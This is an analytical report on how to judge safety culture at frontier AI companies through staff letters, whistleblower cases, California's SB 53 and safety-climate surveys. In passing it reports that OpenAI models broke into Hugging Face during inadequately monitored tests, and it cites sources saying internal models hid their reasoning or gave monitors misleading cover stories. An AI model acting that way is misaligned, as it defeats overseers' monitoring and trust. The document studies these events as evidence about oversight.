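Whether zero signatures is surprising depends on the expected rate. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, Alphabet's rate of 0.1% would produce one signature on average, with a 37% chance of none. DeepMind's rate of 1.9% would produce 19 on average, with a negligible chance of none. How much we can infer from the lack of signatures at xAI therefore depends on the unresolved question of whether to divide Google's signatures by Alphabet's headcount or DeepMind's. The calculation isn't worth doing for the Chinese developers, because the letter was a request to the US government,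 and an engineer in Hangzhou or Beijing would have had little reason to sign it and perhaps good reason not to.

### Staff influence on company policy in 2026

The number of signatures on a letter does not measure whether a company's leaders listened. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes several decisions OpenAI made after pressure from researchers. Its president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Researchers at Anthropic also complicated that company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

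OpenAI's spokesperson said that internal debate was good but that the company's policy positions ultimately followed from "what we're seeing in our own technology". People close to the companies, however, told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and growing scrutiny of safety incidents. They said executives now saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour.

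These explanations are hard to separate when staff, voters and lawmakers all want the same thing. Brockman's cancelled donation is the best evidence for staff influence, because a company that only wanted favourable rules would have had a reason to keep funding political allies. But public criticism of the group may have mattered more than the researchers' objections. Google's staff and the government wanted opposite things from the company's Pentagon contract, and Google sided with the government.

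Where researchers did get their way, their bargaining power may explain it better than a shared concern for safety. The best machine-learning researchers are so scarce that a few were offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. If so, a company might behave more cautiously because its researchers are expensive to replace, even if its leaders' assumptions about danger haven't changed. OpenAI's staff also threatened to quit in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, so this bargaining power isn't specific to safety.

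Google's history fits this explanation. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire. The signatories were nearly 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees, while the thousand who signed the letter to Pichai in 2026 were about 0.5%. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, whereas The Next Web estimates the market for classified AI work at tens of billions. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs across the industry had also weakened their position.

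If executives have learned to expect an argument from their researchers before every risky decision, that expectation is arguably part of how the company treats danger, even if it began with a shortage of talent. But it would be fragile. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said automation was already making it harder for staff to push back, and automating AI research would make the remaining researchers easier to replace.

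## Whistleblower accounts and how companies respond

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, either inside the company or outside it. Whistleblowers usually act alone or with one or two colleagues, unlike people who sign an open letter as part of a large group. They also tend to describe specific events, which someone with access could confirm or refute. The company then has to respond, and outsiders can sometimes see how it does so.

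How much outsiders can check depends on who receives the report.

| Type of account | Who receives it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | A manager, a hotline or the board | Almost nothing at the time; perhaps later, whether documents or witnesses confirm the warning and the answer |
| Report to a regulator | A body such as a state attorney general or the EU's AI Office | The complaint, if someone publishes it; any fine or court case that follows |
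| Public disclosure | Everyone | The person's name and job, the dates, any documents, and the company's reply |
| Anonymous leak | A journalist | The journalist's record, how the article describes its sources, and whether the company denies the story |

The same complaint can pass through several of these channels, and it usually becomes public because someone was unhappy with the company's response. Outsiders therefore hear about worse responses than average, because an engineer whose manager promptly fixes a reported fault has little reason to go to the press.

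### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), The New York Times reported the exchange, and twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives cited it in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

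The warnings alone are weak evidence of a bad culture. At a company with ten thousand employees, someone is always worried, and a well-run company probably hears more worries than a badly run one. The reported answer is more informative. Executives with a strong safety culture might have added monitoring, delayed the tests or explained why the risk was acceptable. Citing the shipping date is hard to reconcile with INSAG's "overriding priority".

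A company's response to a whistleblower generally deserves more attention than the accusation. An accuser may be mistaken, know only part of what happened, or hold a grudge. The response comes from people with authority, and it shows what they do when a safety concern interferes with their plans. Companies can also be compared by asking whether managers investigated, whether they changed anything, and whether they punished the person who spoke up.

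The answers can differ within one company. OpenAI eventually acted on the danger by pausing some of its training and building new monitors. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it announced that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, the new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The people who built the monitors knew about the breach, so the replay probably overstates how well they work. Even so, the result supports the two employees because it suggests better monitoring could have caught the problem in time.

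### Agreements that forbid criticism

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract that forbids a person from criticising a current or former employer. Contracts are unusually good evidence because outsiders can read a leaked copy, and a standard contract reflects company policy rather than one manager's reaction.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's agreements in Vox. They had no end date, and people who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Altman may have been telling the truth,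 since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. If so, either nobody who understood the terms thought they were worth raising with him, or he did not listen.

Within days of the first article, OpenAI began releasing former staff from the agreements and removed the terms from its standard departure papers. This quick response is little evidence of a strong safety culture, because the terms had become a scandal and keeping them would have harmed OpenAI more than dropping them. A company with a weak culture would very probably have done the same. In this case the original contract is better evidence than the response, because OpenAI chose it without public scrutiny.

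NDTV reported that OpenAI pledged in a letter that summer not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the person. Senior people are presumably the most likely to negotiate a mutual agreement, and they also tend to know the most.

In July 2024 journalists obtained a complaint that anonymous whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the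 non-disparagement terms. An official would settle this complaint mostly by comparing the contracts with the rule, not by judging anyone's motives. The SEC does not normally confirm or deny its investigations, so the lack of a public statement is not evidence for either side.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in some of its severance agreements. The operator of the LessWrong forum said so publicly, and Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish confirmed it in July 2024. He wrote that routine use of the clauses conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic had been removing them since June, and that it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In October, Anthropic added a version of this promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy. There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever threatened vested shares, an important difference from OpenAI. But it started removing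 the clauses only after OpenAI's scandal had given any AI company with such clauses good reason to look for them.

The promise covers criticism about safety but does not lift confidentiality duties. Mrinank Sharma says such duties stopped him from sharing two documents after he left.

Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, who published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. The clause was part of a severance agreement she had signed in 2017. Meta went to an arbitrator, who within days issued an interim order that she stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks. Meta said the book mixed old news with false accusations, and that the company had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. The order did not bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller. A British member of parliament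 later said that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta stressed that she had entered into the agreement voluntarily.

Meta could have denied the claims in Wynn-Williams's memoir without enforcing its contract with her, as companies often do with embarrassing memoirs. Enforcing the contract brought bad publicity and only partly silenced her, so the decision is fairly good evidence of how Meta's leaders treated a public critic. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the book is mostly about Facebook's executives and its dealings with governments, and Wynn-Williams left the company long before Meta Superintelligence Labs existed. We also don't know how OpenAI would have treated a similar memoir in 2023. Still, a Meta researcher who is thinking of speaking out about a model has presumably heard what happened to Wynn-Williams.

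### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

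The three replied a week later with a four-page letter. They addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

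Each of them also gave an individual account:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not done so.
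- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

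According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. The lawmakers who wrote to Altman asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November.

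Either side's account could be true. Secrets about the design of a frontier model are valuable, and the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Even a company with an excellent safety culture might become strict about information after that. Many people who value privacy use disappearing messages, but as a result, evidence that could have cleared or implicated the researchers may no longer exist. The three report different reasons for their dismissals, which could mean either that they committed separate violations or that the company was looking for pretexts.

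Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That history raises the suspicion of retaliation, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for an engineer in the billing department. Raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so almost any safety researcher whom a company dismisses will have raised some. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies dismiss 1% of their staff for misconduct every year and that OpenAI has 300 people working on safety. It would then dismiss about three of them a year for ordinary reasons, and all three could truthfully say that they had warned about something. Three dismissals at once would be unusual, but because they followed a single investigation, they would count as one event rather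 than three.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not say what information was allegedly leaked. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relays Aschenbrenner's account from a podcast. He said he had warned board members that the company's security was inadequate, and that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his departure.

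In both cases, OpenAI treated contact between safety researchers and outside experts as a breach, while the researchers considered it normal work. OpenAI may have been intolerant of outside scrutiny, or it may have left its rules vague in an area where researchers and security staff have different instincts. If the rules were vague, OpenAI had more than two years after Aschenbrenner's dismissal to clarify them.

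The October dismissals are therefore a difficult test for the idea that responses reveal more than accusations. The company chose a drastic response, but outsiders don't know what it was responding to. We can be more confident that a dismissal without a clear public explanation can encourage the concealment INSAG warned about, even if the company had a good reason. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke will tend to avoid doing anything similar, including talking frankly with auditors.

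OpenAI could reduce that effect by letting somebody independent review the evidence and publish a conclusion. An employer normally has good reason to keep a dismissal private, but that reason is weaker here because all three have discussed theirs in public. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access, a prediction outsiders can check.

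### Safety concerns and other disputes at work

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company.

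Outsiders cannot determine whether she discriminated against a colleague. Her objection to the feature concerned harm to users, including children who might get past the age checks, but not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. How OpenAI handled her objections would be better evidence of its safety culture, for example whether anyone tested the age checks and whether a bad result could have stopped the launch. That evidence would be informative even if the discrimination complaint was entirely justified.

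One useful test of a complaint is whether, if true, it would mean that a model is more dangerous than the company admits or than it needs to be. The warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach easily pass this test, as does Aschenbrenner's warning about security, since a thief could misuse a stolen model. Beiermeister's objection also passes, though it concerns a narrower kind of harm. Most of Wynn-Williams's accusations do not pass. A company's treatment of any complainant can still affect its safety culture, because employees who see a colleague punished for complaining about harassment or politics may decide that complaining about a model is risky too.

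An engineer at Google DeepMind has taken a dispute with the company to an employment tribunal, the British court for workplace claims. A claim is only an allegation until the tribunal rules on it, but a tribunal case can produce better evidence than statements on social media. Both sides have to disclose relevant documents, witnesses answer questions under oath, and the tribunal publishes its judgments. British law protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting, in the public interest, matters such as a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal duty. A judge therefore has to separate protected warnings from other disputes, which outsiders can rarely do. Many claims settle before a hearing, often on confidential terms, and the public then learns hardly anything.

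### Research on whistleblowers and internal reports

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each one, Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and press reports and filled in 58 fields. Where the sources left a field unclear for some cases, the study gives a range.

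| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they accused | At least 90% |
| Had some moral motive | At least 87% |
| Also had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

These figures describe famous whistleblowers whose reports got through. Beri and Baker point out that people who stayed anonymous are less likely to end up on such lists, so the share who stay anonymous is surely higher than 13% among whistleblowers in general. The figure for retaliation could be too high, because dismissals are more newsworthy than polite replies. The table does not imply a 60% chance that any given dismissal, such as Korbak's, was retaliation. The sample is also small enough that chance alone could move a share of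 57% by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

Companies often suggest that an accuser is bitter, and this would have been true in at least a third of the cases in the study. But the study also found a moral motive in nearly all of the cases. An accuser's grudge is a reason to look for documents or a second witness rather than dismiss the complaint.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to somebody outside it. Often, then, people report externally after an internal report did not satisfy them. Consistent with this, NAVEX Global (2018), which sells internal reporting systems, cites a study by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal in which companies with more external whistleblowing later faced more lawsuits and performed worse.

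Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found the opposite for reports made inside a company. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms, and the firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they write that a high number of reports does not necessarily mean that a firm has more problems, and they compare such a firm with a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table.

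Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports a modest link between greater use of internal reporting systems and fewer lawsuits. When a firm's use of its system was higher by one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average firm and one in the top sixth), it had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. The study cannot prove that the reports caused the difference, since well-managed firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The typical report was also about theft, harassment or accounting. Misconduct such as theft is easier to recognize than a safety problem at an AI company, where an engineer who thinks a model's test results look odd may not know whether there is anything to report.

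The main lesson still carries over to AI companies, because it follows from simple arithmetic:

internal reports = problems that staff notice × share that they report

Suppose staff at one company notice 100 problems in a year and report 60% of them, while staff at another notice 200 and report 10%. The first company receives 60 reports and the second receives 20, even though the first has half as many problems. A rise in reports can therefore be good news, and a year without any is worrying at a company where thousands of people are working on something new and dangerous. But a high count doesn't prove that a company is healthy, since one with 600 problems and a 10% reporting rate also gets 60 reports.

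Outsiders seldom see these numbers. Investors typically can't get them, Welch said in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, and he doubted that companies would ever make the reports public. Even if frontier AI companies published their counts, the counts would be comparable only if the companies defined a report in the same way. A message to a hotline clearly counts, but a worried comment in a colleague's document may do more good and never be recorded.

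### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The channel is for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules.

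The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses, so a chief executive cannot easily claim later that nobody mentioned the problem.

SB 53 also bans retaliation against these employees for reporting such matters to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

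Outsiders cannot answer that question about Korbak, Wang and Balesni. But the law would help them only if they had made a protected report, perhaps by warning a superior about a catastrophic risk. Talking to METR, Redwood Research or a newspaper does not count, because none of them is on the law's list of recipients. *A Right to Warn* had gone further, asking companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Companies reasonably object that an employee could misjudge whether those processes have failed and reveal secrets that help a thief or a rival.

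From 2027, the law requires the attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office receives. This will show whether people use the external route at all, but it won't allow a comparison of companies. A rise from 10 to 20 reports could reflect more danger, more trust in the attorney general, or several reports from one angry team at one company.

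The internal records would be much more useful, and the law requires companies to show them only to their own leaders. A company that wanted to demonstrate a healthy culture could publish some figures anyway:

- Reports per 100 eligible employees would allow for company size, but readers could interpret a high rate in either direction.
- The share of reports that are anonymous is a rough sign of fear, and it is easier to interpret than anonymous signatures on a letter because everyone is using the same channel.
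- The time from a report to the first decision is harder to misread, since faster is nearly always better.
- The share of reports that led to a change in a test, a safeguard or a launch date is the closest of these figures to safety culture itself.

Companies could manipulate all of these measures if nobody checks them. For example, a manager could close every case within a day by rejecting it. An auditor who read a sample of the reports would soon notice this, and would also learn whether staff were using the channel to report dangerous models or to make minor workplace complaints. Published scorecards already rate companies' whistleblowing policies, but a policy doesn't show whether anyone trusts the channel it describes.

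### What two dozen anonymous sources can support

People who don't trust any official channel can talk to a journalist. One of the broadest examples is Mills's November 2026 Axios report on Anthropic and OpenAI, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Her sources said many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release the most powerful internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

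The accounts of two dozen anonymous sources are good evidence that the disagreement exists. A single source might be a crank or have a private feud, but two dozen are unlikely to have all invented the same dispute, and their differing opinions make a coordinated campaign less likely. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denies that its staff are worried. Some of the background is also public, such as the role of unreleased models in the Hugging Face breach.

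The article is much weaker evidence about how common the worry is. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them in July, so two dozen people would be 0.15% of the total even if they all worked there, and some of the sources did not. We can infer almost nothing about the share of employees who are worried from the number of sources, because worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist who is writing about worries. The sources also may not be independent. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, so a reporter could hear the same story about a model from five people who all heard it at the same dinner.

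Claims about the models themselves need even more caution. Mills reports, from her sources, that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An engineer who had read the logs could know this, but a colleague who had only heard about them could misreport it in good faith. Mills does not say what each source had seen. Editors often leave out such details because they would help a company identify the person, and although this protection makes people more willing to talk, it also makes their claims harder to assess.

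The article also can't show which company has the better culture, since it mostly discusses the two together. To compare them, a reader would want to know how many sources worked at each company, how many had raised the matter internally first, and what answer they got. Even then, the comparison would cover only the people who chose to talk. Finding out how many of their colleagues agree would require asking all employees the same question.

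## What staff surveys can show

In a safety-climate survey, everyone at a company gets the same questions, including people who would never resign in protest, sign a letter or call a journalist. If most people reply, the survey avoids the worst selection effects of individual testimony, but it still captures only what staff notice and are willing to admit. Factories, power plants and hospitals have used such surveys for decades, so researchers have been able to compare the answers with injuries, shutdowns and a few disasters, but there is much less evidence on AI companies.

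### From individual answers to a company score

The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published the first well-known safety-climate questionnaire in 1980. It had 40 statements, and 20 workers in each of 20 factories rated how far they agreed with each one. Factories with better scores tended to get better rankings from experienced safety inspectors.

Most later questionnaires work the same way. Researchers divide climate into a few dimensions and write several statements for each, because people can misread any single one. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The samples below are invented but typical in style.

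| Dimension | Statement for a factory | Statement for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Management's commitment | Managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard | Managers act quickly when someone reports a worrying test result |
| Priority of safety | We skip steps when we fall behind schedule | We shorten safety tests when a launch is close |
| Speaking up | I can report a mistake without getting the blame | I can question a launch without harming my career |
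| Knowledge | I know how to shut down my machine in an emergency | I know who can stop a training run and how to reach them |

Agreeing with the statements about skipped steps and shortened tests is a bad sign, so researchers reverse the scores for those answers, counting a 2 as a 4. Including negative statements also helps them spot people who tick "agree" for everything.

A person's score is usually the average of their answers. The company's score is then the average across people, or the share who chose 4 or 5. Climate is supposed to be a shared perception, however, so a careful researcher first checks whether colleagues agree with each other. One common index is:

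agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance if everyone answered at random)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. By convention, researchers treat an average as a group's climate only if the index is at least 0.7.

Suppose half the staff at one company answer 3 and half answer 4, while at a second company half answer 2 and half answer 5. Both companies average 3.5, and half the staff at each chose 4 or 5. But the index is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875 at the first company and 1 − 2.25/2 = −0.125 at the second, which researchers would normally report as zero. The second company has no common climate, and every answer there is 1.5 points from the average. Its product engineers may be content while its safety researchers are alarmed.

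### Climate scores and accidents

In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety. Individuals' views of the safety climate had a correlation of only −0.14 with accidents and injuries, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. When researchers averaged the views of a whole group, the correlation was −0.39, the strongest link to accidents of any factor in the analysis. Squaring these figures shows that climate accounts for about 2% of the variation for individuals and 15% for groups. Averaging presumably helps because it cancels out individual moods and grudges.

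A correlation between safety climate and injuries does not show which came first. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries from before the survey from studies that counted later ones. Organisation-level climate had correlations of about −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones, so injuries predicted climate somewhat better than the reverse. People who have just seen a colleague hurt naturally rate their employer's safety lower.

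An AI company's staff would probably react in a similar way. A survey at OpenAI in August 2026, just after its models' breach of Hugging Face became known, would have recorded some of the shock as well as the company's long-standing habits. By December, the new monitoring might have reassured staff, or the October dismissals might have frightened them. Comparing an August survey at one company with a December survey at another would therefore be unfair to one of the companies, and we wouldn't know which one.

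Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to the present. Staff's perception of management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor among the dimensions they examined. That is a good reason to ask AI staff what managers do when someone raises a concern, as well as whether people feel able to raise one.

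A nuclear plant is a closer comparison to an AI company than an ordinary factory is, because the main worry in both is a rare disaster. A 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes covered 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all of those then operating. Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on several measures of performance in the same year, and some of the links held a year later. The researchers came from the industry's own safety institute and from its regulator, which would not necessarily want the same result. But none of the sites had a meltdown, so the study could link survey scores only to lesser problems such as unplanned shutdowns.

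There are too few frontier AI companies to repeat this study on them, even with perfect incident data. Chance alone will produce a correlation stronger than 0.25, in either direction, about one time in twenty among 63 sites, and one stronger than 0.67 just as often among nine companies. With so few companies, a true correlation as strong as Christian's −0.39 would be very hard to detect, so the case for using these surveys at AI companies will have to rest mostly on evidence from other industries.

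### Texas City, where staff gave warning

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel on its safety culture. BP set up and paid for the panel, and James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it.

The panel had to distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and burns, from process safety, which concerns releases of dangerous chemicals. BP had reduced its personal injury rates before the explosion. According to the panel's statement, quoted by CBS News, the company "mistakenly interpreted" this improvement as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too.

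AI companies could make a similar mistake. A company might become very good at stopping its chatbot from insulting people or explaining how to pick a lock, and its staff might sincerely report that it takes safety seriously. Those answers would be little evidence of whether anybody monitors an unreleased model that can break into other companies' computers. If the survey questions mention only "safety", respondents can choose which kind to answer about.

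The Baker Panel avoided this problem by asking specifically about process safety. *The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) describes how the panel also interviewed people, visited refineries and read documents. Thousands of employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries answered the questionnaire, which covered topics including reporting, training, equipment and support from supervisors. Workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, were generally the most positive. Managers tended to give more positive answers than the operators and maintenance workers who were closest to the hazards.

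The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) surveyed staff at five BP refineries after the explosion at Texas City. Shock could explain some of the bad answers from Texas City, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other four sites, and the panel concluded that all five had significant problems with process safety culture. BP gave the panel access to the refineries, which did similar work and had the same owner, and everyone answered the same questions. Comparing rival AI companies would be harder, but the panel showed that outsiders can run a comparative survey in a dangerous industry without losing their independence. BP could comment on the factual accuracy of the panel's report, but the panel alone decided its final content, according to the report. Carolyn Merritt, the Chemical Safety Board's chairman, said the panel had done its work in a "thorough, independent,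 and credible manner".

The consultancy Telos had finished an earlier survey at Texas City in January 2005, two months before the explosion. Workers ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. One employee wrote that "safety is a pat on the back". The refinery's own management had commissioned the survey, so the people with the power to act had been warned, though two months may have been too little time to change a refinery.

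### Snorre A, where they did not

Staff on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform off Norway, answered a safety culture survey in 2003. On 28 November 2004 the platform's operator, Statoil, lost control of a well during drilling work. Gas came up through the seabed and surrounded the platform, but did not catch fire. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) recount that most people left by helicopter while about 35 stayed to regain control of the well.

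The blowout gave the sociologist Stian Antonsen a rare chance to compare a 2003 survey with the findings of two accident investigations soon afterwards. The survey answers had been largely favourable, but the investigators described an organisation that had failed to follow its own procedures, assess its risks properly or keep enough barriers in place on the well. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen concluded that such surveys are a doubtful way to predict major accidents, and that anyone assessing a culture should use other methods too.

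People on the platform may have considered their habits normal and answered sincerely, as Schein's model would predict. Some may also have answered out of loyalty, or with falls and burns in mind.

The crew's rescue of the platform shows another difficulty. According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh, the crew violated several safety regulations when they restored main power and pumped drilling mud to stop the gas. The preparations that led to the blowout had also broken rules. Many questionnaires include a statement such as "people here always follow procedures", and an honest "no" would not distinguish the carelessness that caused the accident from the improvisation that ended it.

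Texas City and Snorre A are only two cases, and people chose to study them because something went badly wrong. We hear much less about favourable surveys at places where nothing happened afterwards. Still, both cases fit the plausible rule that bad results deserve more weight than good ones. Staff have more reasons to flatter their employer in a survey than to exaggerate its faults. They may feel loyal, own shares or fear that someone will trace their answers.

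Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a strong safety culture has a 90% chance of a favourable survey result and one with a weak culture has a 60% chance. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a company's culture is weak would lower that to 40% after a favourable result (a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67) and raise it to 80% after an unfavourable one (a ratio of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4).

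Interviews can reveal some of what questionnaires miss. The Norwegian National Rail Administration used both in 2010, and the results differed. Rolfsen (2017) argues in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* that questionnaires alone are insufficient for this reason. A follow-up study a year later found that the organisation had worked hard to improve, but Rolfsen thinks those efforts suffered from the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to correct. An AI company that publishes poor survey results and a long list of reforms might have the same problem.

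### What AI staff have told researchers

Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, spoke to more than 200 people for a March 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department. Some worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, while others were officials or outside experts. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that staff at some leading companies had significant concerns about safety. One person told Gladstone that their employer had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their employer could not contain a very advanced system.

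These interviews were an early sign of complaints that became public later that year, when Leike and others left OpenAI, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies. Gladstone protected the people it quoted by not naming their employers, so readers can't tell whether two complaints concern the same company. The more than 200 people interviewed were not a random sample, and not all of them could describe an AI company from the inside. Gladstone also used the report to recommend strict new controls on AI, so sceptics may wonder which quotations it left out.

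*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about what AI companies should do. Of the 92 experts who received the questionnaire, 51 responded, rating 50 statements. Agreement was very high, with 98% in favour of measures such as assessing risks before releasing a model. These answers are espoused values, which a respondent can hold sincerely while working for a company that cuts its tests short.

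The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to report risks, is asking much better questions for this purpose. It worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board approved it. The topics include what concerns people might raise, what stops them from doing so, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. The core survey takes about five minutes and an extended version takes ten.

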